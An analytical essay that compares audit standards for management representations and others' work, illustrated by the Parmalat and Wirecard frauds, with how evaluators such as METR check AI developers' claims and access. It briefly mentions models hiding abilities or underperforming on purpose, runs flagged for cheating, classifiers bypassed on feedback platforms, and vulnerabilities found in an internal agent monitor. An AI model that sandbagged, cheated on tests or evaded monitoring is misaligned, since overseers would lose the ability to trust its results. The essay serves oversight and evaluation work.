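A sceptic could say that the letter exists mainly to protect the auditor, who can produce it if fraud comes out and say that management lied. The PCAOB supplies a sample letter, and a company could sign much the same text every year. The signatories vouch for its contents only "to the best of our knowledge and belief". An executive who has already falsified the accounts has little reason to hesitate before signing a false letter.

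Defenders can answer that honest managers act differently when asked in writing. The IAASB argued that a written request may prompt management to consider the matter more rigorously than a spoken one, and that a change to the requested wording can alert the auditor to a problem. Under AS 2805, auditors should also tailor the letter to the company. Management writes any exception into the relevant sentence, so a letter with an unexpected "except for" can be more useful than one with no exceptions.

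The IAASB offered this as reasoning and did not measure the effect. Enforcement cases can't settle the question either, because they include only lies that somebody caught. If a letter stopped an executive from lying, or led one to find a mistake, there would be nothing to prosecute. Auditors could test this better by recording management's spoken answers first and then counting how many change before anyone signs.

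The known errors in AI developers' claims look mostly like honest mistakes, though the sceptic is right about determined liars. Suppose Model M's developer would confirm 96 claims, of which 76 are true, 16 are honest mistakes and four are lies.

| What the letter achieves | False claims still confirmed | Share of confirmed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 79% |
| Fear of punishment stops three of the four lies | 17 | 82% |
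| Checking before signing finds half of the mistakes | 12 | 86% |
| Both | 9 | 89% |

With these invented numbers, making the developer check its claims is worth more than threatening it with punishment. The result would reverse if most false claims were lies. Known cases are a poor guide to whether they are, since developers disclose their mistakes more readily than their deceptions. The threat of punishment can also encourage checking, because executives who could be penalized for something they should have known have a good reason to order a check.

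### The letter compared with the AI checklist

METR's assurance checklist serves a similar purpose to the letter, but the two differ in almost every formal respect.

| | Representation letter | METR's assurance checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Normally the chief executive and chief financial officer | The company answers, and METR's reports name no signatory |
| Date | The date of the auditor's report, or shortly before it | No fixed date |
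| Coverage | Responsibility for the accounts, completeness, fraud, intentions, recent events | Hidden abilities, written reasoning, the evaluator's access, essential information withheld |
| Publication | Goes to the auditor and the board's audit committee | METR has published its questions and, for some models, a summary of the answers |
| Follow-up | The auditor must investigate contradictions | METR asks further questions at its discretion, with the developer's cooperation |
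| Penalty for falsehood | Civil penalties, and criminal ones for wilful violations | None under Rule 13b2-2 |
| Refusal | Usually no audit opinion | No fixed consequence |

The letter's date would have mattered for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because OpenAI had already answered the most critical questions when it warned METR of a possible bug in the checkpoint. A letter dated to match METR's report would have made OpenAI state whether those answers still held. AS 2805 includes a short form for a similar purpose, in which management confirms that it has learned of nothing that would change its previous letter. Such a form would also suit the questionnaire answers that OpenAI updated for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because whoever signed it would have to consider the answers that hadn't changed.

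The checklist's questions cover AI development better than the letter's would, since no standard auditing question would reveal that a model had underperformed on purpose during training. But the letter is better at assigning responsibility. Management uses it to confirm responsibility for the accounts and for the controls that prevent fraud, whereas a developer who answers "no known reason" on the checklist accepts no such duty.

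AI evaluators can be more open than auditors about what they were told. Investors don't normally see a representation letter, but METR published a table that matched each of its key assumptions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to a summary of what OpenAI had asserted. Outsiders, including former employees, could read those summaries and object. This openness depends on the developer, as METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers in 2025.

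METR's follow-up questions have sometimes been as demanding as an auditor's, as in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. But METR chose to ask them and Anthropic chose to answer. No rule requires evaluators to follow up on contradictions the way the auditing standard requires auditors to.

### What evaluators could adopt now

Evaluators could copy most of the letter's form without any new law. An evaluator could ask for the signatures of a named senior person, such as the head of training, and of the executive responsible for safety. It could also ask how the developer checked each answer, and require a final confirmation on the day it publishes. For Model M, the letter might read: "As of the date of your report, and after inspecting a random sample of the reward function's inputs, we know of no case in which it received the chain of thought, except those listed below."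 Signing this would commit the developer to having done a check, but an honest developer with a small problem could list it as an exception and still sign.

An evaluator could also announce in advance what it will do if a developer won't sign a written representation. It might withhold any conclusion that depends on the missing statement and say why. The contract has to include this policy from the start. Otherwise, a developer that can block conclusions based on non-public information, as OpenAI could in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, might also block any mention of its refusal.

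Contracts can also supply some of the penalty. A developer could agree to let the evaluator publicly withdraw its report if a signed statement turns out to be false. Withdrawal would hurt a developer that uses the report to reassure customers much more than one that has little use for it.

The rest has to come from law, because only a legislature or regulator can create criminal penalties or make it illegal to threaten an evaluator for objecting. A contract between a developer and an evaluator also can't bind outsiders, whereas the SEC can pursue a customer or supplier who misleads an auditor under an executive's direction. The equivalent in AI might be a data contractor that gave an evaluator false records at the developer's request.

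Refusing to give an opinion is the hardest audit practice for AI evaluators to copy. A US public company has to file audited accounts, so an auditor who disclaims an opinion creates a serious problem for it. METR's evaluations have been voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the questions can decline to have one. METR wrote that readers should not interpret its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Asking developers to sign a stricter representation letter might lead some to stop taking part, unless customers, insurers or the law required the result.

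Heavier penalties could also make the answers less informative. The draft of ISA 580 included a request for management to state that its internal controls were adequate. Many respondents objected, and some said managers might have to carry out a separate, extensive exercise before signing. The IAASB dropped the request, saying respondents had misunderstood it. AI developers' lawyers would probably object similarly to a broad statement that training had not taught a model to hide anything. They would be more likely to accept a narrower statement about which inputs staff had inspected and what they had found, which would also be more useful to an evaluator.

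## What must auditors check before using someone else's work?

Besides management's statements, auditors use a lot of other people's work, such as a company's sales records, an actuary's estimate of its pension costs, or another firm's audit of a foreign subsidiary. Auditing standards set conditions that depend mainly on who did the work and how much influence the company had over them. In the table, ISA standards are international and AS standards are American.

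| Who did the work | What the auditor checks | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| The company's staff and systems | Accuracy, completeness and level of detail | ISA 500, AS 1105 |
| An expert the company employs or hires | Competence and objectivity, then data, assumptions and methods | ISA 500, AS 1105 |
| An expert the auditor hires | Competence and objectivity, with extra work if the expert has ties to the company | ISA 620, AS 1210 |
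| The company's internal auditors | Standing, competence and method, then a sample of their work | ISA 610, AS 2605 |
| Another audit firm | Competence and independence, then either supervision or formally divided responsibility | ISA 600 (Revised), AS 1206 |

### Records the company produced

An auditor who checks a company's revenue by multiplying its prices by its sales volumes will get a wrong answer if either set of figures is wrong. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023) uses this example to explain why auditors need evidence that a company's information is accurate and complete. They must also judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. A developer's average benchmark score could be accurate but not detailed enough for an evaluator, who needs results for each task to see where the model refused or cheated.

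Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the auditor can test either the information or the company's controls over it, which are the procedures meant to prevent and catch errors. Testing a control can take much less work. For example, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms for almost a year. An evaluator could have found this gap in an afternoon by sending a prohibited request through one of those platforms and then looking for it in the logs, because the request would have gone through and left no record.

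Under AS 1105, an auditor who tests items chosen for a particular feature, such as unusually large payments, also can't project the results onto the remaining items. The same limit applies to the transcripts OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the Hugging Face attack.

A newer paragraph of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and then passed to its auditor, such as a bank statement saved as a PDF. The auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. These requirements apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An evaluator who gets another laboratory's results from the developer also needs to know whether they were changed, and can usually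 find out by asking the laboratory for its own copy.

The IAASB is also revising ISA 500. It published a draft on August 5, 2026, and is taking comments until December 15, according to its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. Its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final text. The current standard tells auditors to "consider" the relevance and reliability of information, and the draft would require them to "evaluate" both, according to the Australian standard-setter's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would decide which of these matter in each case.

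Checking for bias would be especially useful for AI evaluators. Anthropic's staff survey, for instance, collected genuine answers to questions that may have been biased. A related proposal would forbid auditors from designing their work to favour evidence that supports the company's figures. Anthropic's follow-up to the survey was one-sided in roughly this way.

Records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. ISA 500 says that a company may delete electronic information after a set period, so the auditor may need to ask the company to keep some of it. An evaluator could make the same request at the start of a contract, before anyone knows which logs will matter.

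### Experts

Companies hire experts for figures that accountants can't produce, such as the value of a mine. Under ISA 500, the auditor evaluates the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, learns enough about the field to understand the work, and decides whether it is suitable evidence. Capability means being able to use that competence, for instance by having enough time. The auditor can't ordinarily treat an expert on the company's payroll, however distinguished, as more objective than its other employees.

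AS 1105 requires auditors to assess whether the company could significantly affect the expert's judgement through employment, ownership, a contract or family ties. The auditor then tests any company data the expert used and evaluates whether the main assumptions are reasonable and the methods appropriate. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence if the work matters more to the conclusion, the risk of error is higher, the company has more influence over the expert, or the expert is less skilled.

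An auditor can also hire its own expert. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, the auditor should not use the expert's work if the expert isn't skilled enough. If the expert has ties to the company, the auditor can find someone else or do additional checks, and an expert with little objectivity gets the same scrutiny as one the company hired. The stricter rule on skill makes sense because an auditor can partly correct for a known bias by examining the assumptions more closely, but can't do much with work by someone who doesn't understand the subject.

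ISA 620, the international standard on the auditor's own experts, is similar. The IAASB recently amended it, and the board's *Experts Narrow Scope Amendments Project Proposal* (2025) explains that the aim was to match new ethics rules on using outside experts. The Accountant's *IAASB makes targeted revisions* reports that the amendments also cover ISAE 3000. An accounting firm that gave assurance on an AI developer's claims under ISAE 3000 would therefore have to consider these rules when it hired machine-learning specialists.

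### Internal auditors

Many large companies employ internal auditors to check whether their controls work. These auditors know the business well and may have already done much of the work the outside auditor needs, but they work for the company. ISA 610 lets the outside auditor use their work only if their position in the company supports their objectivity, they are competent, and they follow a systematic and disciplined method that includes quality control.

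The American rules are now in AS 2605, which largely carries over an older text, the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*. Under that text, the outside auditor checks whether the head of internal audit reports to a sufficiently senior officer and has direct access to the board, and whether the board oversees that person's hiring and firing. The auditor also checks whether the company stops internal auditors from auditing departments where they recently worked.

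The outside auditor then tests some of the internal auditors' work by examining the same items or similar ones and comparing the results. ISA 610 also requires the outside auditor to redo some of the work. Under both sets of rules, the outside auditor does more of the work directly as the risk of error or the amount of judgement increases. Under the archived American text, internal auditors' work can't replace the outside auditor's own tests when the stakes are high and either the risk or the amount of judgement is also high. The outside auditor also can't share responsibility for the opinion with the internal auditors.

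Internal auditors sometimes work directly under the outside auditor's supervision. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) added rules for this arrangement where national law allows it. Australia's revised standard (AUASB, 2013) prohibits it. An AI evaluator does much the same when it asks the developer's engineers to run its tests, often because nobody else can operate the developer's systems. In that case, the evaluator should at least choose the tasks, watch the runs and collect the raw output directly.

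### Other audit firms

A multinational company may have dozens of subsidiaries, and one firm rarely audits all of them. Under ISA 600 (Revised), the firm that signs the group's audit report must direct and supervise the other auditors and review their work. The revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2023, according to ICAEW's *The changing nature of group audits*. It counts the other auditors as members of the engagement team, as the accounting firm MAH notes in *ISA 600 (Revised)*. The British regulator, the FRC, explains in its *ISA (UK) 600 Exposure Draft* that the group auditor needs this involvement because another auditor may miss an error in a subsidiary's accounts, and the group auditor may then miss it too.

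American rules let the lead auditor either supervise the other firm or divide responsibility with it and name it in the report. Supervision includes checking the other firm's skill, independence and ethics and telling it in writing about the risks the lead auditor has identified, according to RSM US's *PCAOB amends requirements for audits involving other auditors*. The PCAOB's *AS 1206*, which covers divided responsibility, replaced an older standard for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2024, according to the audit industry body CAQ (2024).

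To divide responsibility under AS 1206, the lead auditor must obtain written statements that the other firm is independent and licensed. The other firm must state that it followed PCAOB standards, and the lead auditor must find that the other firm knows the relevant accounting and reporting rules. In some cases the other firm must be registered with the PCAOB. If the lead auditor can't divide responsibility, it must do the necessary work on the part of the company the other firm audited, qualify or disclaim its opinion, or withdraw.

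### Where AI evidence fits

The test scores that a developer's capability team reports are company-produced information, so an evaluator should check that they are accurate and complete. For Model M's 30%, the evaluator should confirm that the figure covers every task in the benchmark and every attempt, including any that crashed. If the team also supplies a judgement, such as that a model scoring 30% could not replace a junior researcher, its role is closer to that of an expert the company employs, and the evaluator should examine its assumptions and methods too.

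That distinction would have been useful in the gpt-oss review, because OpenAI didn't share its thresholds. An auditor in METR's position might accept the scores after testing them, but would lack the evidence to accept OpenAI's conclusion about what they meant. OpenAI's team is highly skilled and may know more about the model than any outsider, but the auditor would still need that evidence because the team's members are employees.

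Some developers also have staff who review the capability team's work. Anthropic, for example, gave METR an internal review of its February 2026 risk report. Such reviewers resemble internal auditors only if they have a similar position in the company. An evaluator could ask who can dismiss the head of the review team, whether the board sees the team's reports unedited, and whether the reviewers helped to train the model. If the reviewers answer to the executive who wants to release the model, their review is better treated as ordinary company-produced information.

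Even a well-placed review team can't settle the hardest questions for an evaluator. For example, judging whether a model is hiding its abilities is high-risk and highly subjective, so the internal-audit rules would require the evaluator to run its own tests. The evaluator could rely on the team much more for simple facts, such as whether staff completed all the planned runs.

When an evaluator checks a review team's work, the items it chooses to recheck determine which errors it can find. Suppose the team read 400 runs of Model M and correctly flagged 20 as cheating, but missed another 20. An evaluator who reread only the flagged runs would agree with every flag and find none of the missed cases. If it instead read 40 of the 380 cleared runs, chosen at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missed case, which would be enough to show that it needed to read more.

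A contractor that the developer pays, such as a security company that attacks the model's safeguards, fits fairly well into the auditing category of a company's outside expert. ISA 500 says outside experts may be less vulnerable to intimidation than employees, but tells auditors to consider their financial interests and other business with the company. An evaluator should therefore read the contract to see who chose the scope, who could edit the findings and whether the contractor expects more work. The fit is weaker on competence, because actuaries and surveyors usually belong to professional bodies that set standards and can discipline them, while people who attack AI models for a living mostly don't. The evaluator has to judge them by the transcripts of their attacks and their previous work.

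An expert paid by the evaluator counts as the evaluator's own, as with the Redwood Research employee who joined the Hugging Face investigation on contract to METR. Under a rule like AS 1210, METR would check that person's skill and any ties to OpenAI, and do more checking if it found any ties.

The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR used as analysts in that investigation are harder to classify. According to the AUASB, the IAASB's draft includes guidance on "technological tools" that might apply, but an auditor's software doesn't normally come from the company under audit. An evaluator would be safer treating the developer's own model like an expert with low objectivity and testing its output as thoroughly as work from the developer's staff. Using another company's model would remove the concern about objectivity, but that model could still make ordinary mistakes.

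The comparison between a second outside evaluator and another audit firm is the weakest of the four. No regulator licenses AI evaluators, and Apollo Research had no common standard it could say it followed when it tested Claude Opus 4, so the conditions in AS 1206 would not be met. The international approach doesn't work much better, because METR has no authority to supervise Apollo and needed Anthropic's permission even to discuss Apollo's tests.

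Before using another evaluator's work, an evaluator should ask who commissioned it and who could have changed it. If the developer paid for a private test, the rules for a company's expert apply. If an organisation publishes results for many models, its figures are more like information from what ISA 500 calls an external information source, such as a central bank that publishes inflation statistics. A single user is less able to influence information that is available to everyone. The same organisation can supply both kinds of work, so the evaluator has to classify each piece separately. It should also ask what the other evaluator relied on, since two evaluators may agree only because the developer gave them the same assurance.

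These categories help an evaluator with two weeks decide what to check most carefully. Information that hardly affects its conclusion needs little checking, even if the developer's staff produced it. But if the conclusion depends on a result that involves judgement and comes from people the developer can promote or dismiss, the audit rules favour examining the raw data and running a separate test.

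### Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003. Its accounts included about €3.95 billion that a Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, supposedly held at Bank of America. This was about 38% of Parmalat's reported assets.

Italian law forced Parmalat to replace Grant Thornton's Italian firm as its main auditor after nine years, and Deloitte's Italian firm took over in 1999. But Grant Thornton continued to audit Bonlat, the subsidiary that supposedly held the cash, so Deloitte relied on Grant Thornton's work there. Grant Thornton in turn relied on a letter, apparently from Bank of America, confirming the balance. According to press reports, Grant Thornton had sent its request for confirmation through Parmalat's own mail.

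Someone had forged the letter, and when Bank of America was finally asked directly, it replied that Bonlat had no such account. The SEC described the forgery in a complaint against Parmalat that December, and Italian courts later convicted the company's founder, Calisto Tanzi, of market manipulation and fraudulent bankruptcy. In 2007, Deloitte agreed to pay Parmalat $149 million to settle the company's claims, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2009, a US judge allowed investors to pursue claims that Deloitte's international organisation was responsible for its Italian firm's work.

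Checking the other auditor's credentials would probably not have prevented this. Grant Thornton was a licensed firm in a well-known network, and a written statement of its independence and competence would have raised no concerns. Today's ISA 600 would have given Deloitte a better chance, because Deloitte would have had to plan its involvement around the largest risks, and a single offshore account with more than a third of the group's assets should have been among them. Even then, Deloitte would have had to look beyond Grant Thornton's conclusion and ask how the letter had arrived.

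A confirmation counts as strong evidence because it comes from someone outside the company. AS 1105 defines it as a written communication that the auditor receives directly from the confirming party. If the company handles the request or the reply, it can make a false balance appear confirmed, so the letter is little more reliable than management's own statement.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The money supposedly came from business that partner companies, mostly in Asia, handled on Wirecard's behalf. Wirecard told its auditor, EY, that a trustee in Singapore held the money in escrow accounts, which a third party controls until certain conditions are met.

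For several years EY accepted the trustee's confirmations of these balances. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had not obtained confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. A reply from the bank's central office would very likely have exposed the problem years earlier, because the bank would have had no record of an account that didn't exist. Singapore prosecutors later charged the trustee company's director with falsifying letters about the balances.

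Other checks did reveal problems. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the revenue from the partner business was real. By then Wirecard claimed to have moved the money to two banks in the Philippines under a new trustee. EY staff reportedly visited branches in Manila that March and met employees who vouched for the accounts. In June, both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were false. EY had also asked Wirecard to transfer part of the money to Germany, but it never arrived.

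Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years. A Munich court had declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void in 2022.

Wirecard had chosen the trustee and could replace it, as it eventually did, so the trustee was less independent than it looked. Under ISA 500, auditors should consider whether a company can influence an outside source through its relationship with that source. By that test, the trustee was much closer to a contractor than to a bank. Classifying it that way would have helped the auditors, because its letters needed to be supported by evidence from someone Wirecard did not pay.

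Direct contact can also fail if the fraudster chooses whom the auditor meets, as the branch visits show. Requesting a transfer was a better test because €1.9 billion is much harder to produce than a document about it. An AI evaluator can likewise ask for something that would be hard to fabricate quickly. For instance, it could pick a session of Model M from a cloud provider's records and ask the developer to open the full log while the evaluator watches.

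American auditing rules once gave the existence of cash as a possible example of a low-risk matter that an outside auditor might not need to test directly after considering internal auditors' work. The example appears in the PCAOB's archived text on internal audit, in a paragraph the PCAOB has since amended. Cash seems easy to check, which is probably why people paid so little attention to how they checked it. AI evaluators may face the same danger with questions such as whether they tested the final checkpoint. Almost anyone at the developer could answer these questions, so an evaluator may not think to ask for proof.

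### Checking sources without settled criteria

One could object that audit rules don't transfer to AI evaluation. Auditors check evidence to decide whether accounts follow established accounting rules, which define revenue, debt and profit in detail. AI evaluators have no equivalent definition of "automating AI research", and developers can change their own thresholds or keep them private.

However, much of the checking doesn't depend on those rules. EY didn't need a theory of accounting to ask a bank whether an account existed. Likewise, an evaluator can check whether all 16 employees answered a survey question, whether transcripts are missing or whether a contractor's report arrived unedited, even if nobody agrees on what makes a model dangerous. Most of the errors evaluators have found in developers' evidence were of this kind.

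The objection is stronger for some of the other duties. An auditor can ask whether an expert's methods are generally accepted in the field, but the best ways to measure AI capabilities are changing quickly and researchers disagree about them. Dividing responsibility requires common standards for the other firm to follow. Even in internal auditing, criteria are hard to keep current. In its *Public Comment Letter to the PCAOB Standard-Setting Project*, the IIA, the internal auditors' professional institute, complains that AS 2605 refers to a professional framework that the institute has since replaced with standards that took effect in January 2025.

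The lack of criteria also makes it harder to know how much checking is enough. A financial auditor can ignore an error that isn't material, but an evaluator can't tell whether a five-point error in Model M's score matters unless it knows which score would change the conclusion. It can partly solve this by choosing a narrower conclusion before it starts. If the conclusion will be that Model M solved between 25% and 35% of the tasks, the evaluator can work out how accurate the developer's count has to be. To do the same for a conclusion that Model M is below the developer's threshold, it needs the developer to share the threshold.

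## How far can access and technical proof replace trust?

Besides checking a developer's answers more carefully, evaluators can arrange the work so that it depends less on those answers. The table lists six ways to do this and the assumption each removes.

| Measure | What the evaluator no longer has to assume | What it still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interviews with staff | The official answer matches what staff know | Someone it interviews knows about the problem and mentions it |
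| Showing the developer's answers to its own staff | Whoever wrote the answer knew everything relevant | Someone who knows better reads the answer and objects |
| A whistleblower channel to the evaluator | Managers would pass on bad news | Someone knows the bad news and will risk reporting it |
| Searching the developer's logs directly | The developer picked a fair selection of records | The logs recorded everything and nobody altered them |
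| Employee-like access | The evaluator knew in advance what to ask for | The evaluator finds what matters before its access ends |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | A computation ran as the developer described | The inputs were complete and it was the right computation |

### Using what the staff know

The evaluator should interview staff before the developer shows them its answers, since their accounts are weaker evidence once they have read the official answer. It should also choose some of the interviewees itself, for example at random from the staff directory, and hold more than one interview, which is all METR had done when its 2025 review came out.

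A whistleblower channel can reveal problems that no evaluator thought to ask about. It works better when more people know about the problem. If each employee who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64% when 20 people know but only 14% when three do. The reports also need to reach the evaluator. In 2025, METR had only Anthropic's statement that there were no reports related to sabotage.

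When evaluators can search the logs themselves, the developer no longer chooses what they see, which caused much of the trouble in the Hugging Face investigation. With direct access, the investigators could have tried their own search terms on the first day instead of waiting for OpenAI to run three rounds of searches. But searching can't find activity that was never logged, such as the traffic that bypassed Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers while logging was switched off.

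### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR combined several of these measures in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster the company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing credits that METR used mostly to analyse data.

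*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access to Anthropic's internal data as "unprecedented". Anthropic offered measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used at each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing figures and, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), employee surveys.

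METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
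| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks can give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far they apply to open-ended work.

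METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This guess depended heavily on judgement because researchers gave different explanations in interviews. One said AI let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat the polls as very loose evidence, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run.

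METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but the benchmark scores, compute figures and staffing numbers were Anthropic's own measurements. METR never had access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun Anthropic's tests on them. One part of METR's conclusion probably depends on those models' scores. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. If Anthropic had tested them more generously than its older models, METR might have mistaken a one-time jump for a new trend. Spending an afternoon running a few randomly chosen benchmarks on one unreleased model would have been a useful check.

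Even with this much access, METR also couldn't investigate whatever it wanted. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

Access reduced METR's reliance on Anthropic, but the public had to rely on METR because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR's own interpretation of the redacted evidence was uncertain, since much of it had several plausible readings.

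The assessment still gave outsiders something to compare with Anthropic's statements. Anthropic had said in its filing to go public that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works for METR but did not see the unredacted report, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

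### Employee-like access

On October 15, while that work was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

METR's team has six members (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories,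 such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

As written, these terms are better than those of the acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. How well they work in practice depends largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets the category of model architecture, because an evaluator might need to discuss architecture to explain why it thinks a model can or can't reason without writing its thoughts down.

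Working inside the company helps most with problems an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. Someone who overhears two engineers discussing a faulty grader can investigate the same day, whereas METR, using questionnaires, found such faults only when it happened to ask about them. But six people can attend only a small share of a large company's meetings, and an employee's access to information usually depends on their role. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

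Evaluators also need access for long enough to check whether developers have fixed the problems they find. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production systems, but METR has not verified this.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report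 it.

Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is nevertheless paying its evaluator, Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the evaluation may not be. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in those businesses being confident in the technology.

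### Is METR independent enough?

When AP (2026) reported the acceleration finding, it called METR an "independent monitoring group". The writer SE Gyges had argued in September that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because of its ties to the company, its staffing and its dependence on access that Anthropic can revoke.

METR's disclosures in November support parts of that case. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, could not have examined more than a small part of Anthropic's research. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That pressure could influence an evaluator even if nobody at the developer made a threat.

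METR's record is the best reply to doubts about its independence. It publicly disputed Anthropic's evidence in its review of the February report, and Anthropic's position on the threshold in its review of the August report. It also disclosed the job offer, had a colleague without that conflict review the work of the person involved, and told readers about the dropped compute check. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for this result. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

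This record is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do when disagreeing would have more serious consequences, since in both reviews it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from existing models was low. METR has not yet publicly concluded that Anthropic must not release a model the company wants to sell. Readers also can't tell how many criticisms METR softened or left out, although it has admitted to omitting some minor ones from its pilot report on four companies.

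Gyges is right if a meaningful check must be able to stop a developer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings. If it is enough for the public to learn things the developer would not have said, METR has already provided a meaningful check. Anthropic could make that check stronger by committing to a fixed term of access and having both sides explain publicly if it ends early.

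### Proving what went into training

Cryptography offers a way to verify some facts without trusting either the developer or an evaluator inside its offices. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With such a proof, a developer could in principle establish a fact about its model without showing anyone the model.

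Proofs about training began with a simpler idea, in which the verifier sees the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that a developer keep a full record of training: the data in order, the code and settings, and regular checkpoints. The developer must also set the random numbers used in training by a method it can't manipulate, so that it can't search for a convenient starting point. The verifier then picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result nearly matches the later one.

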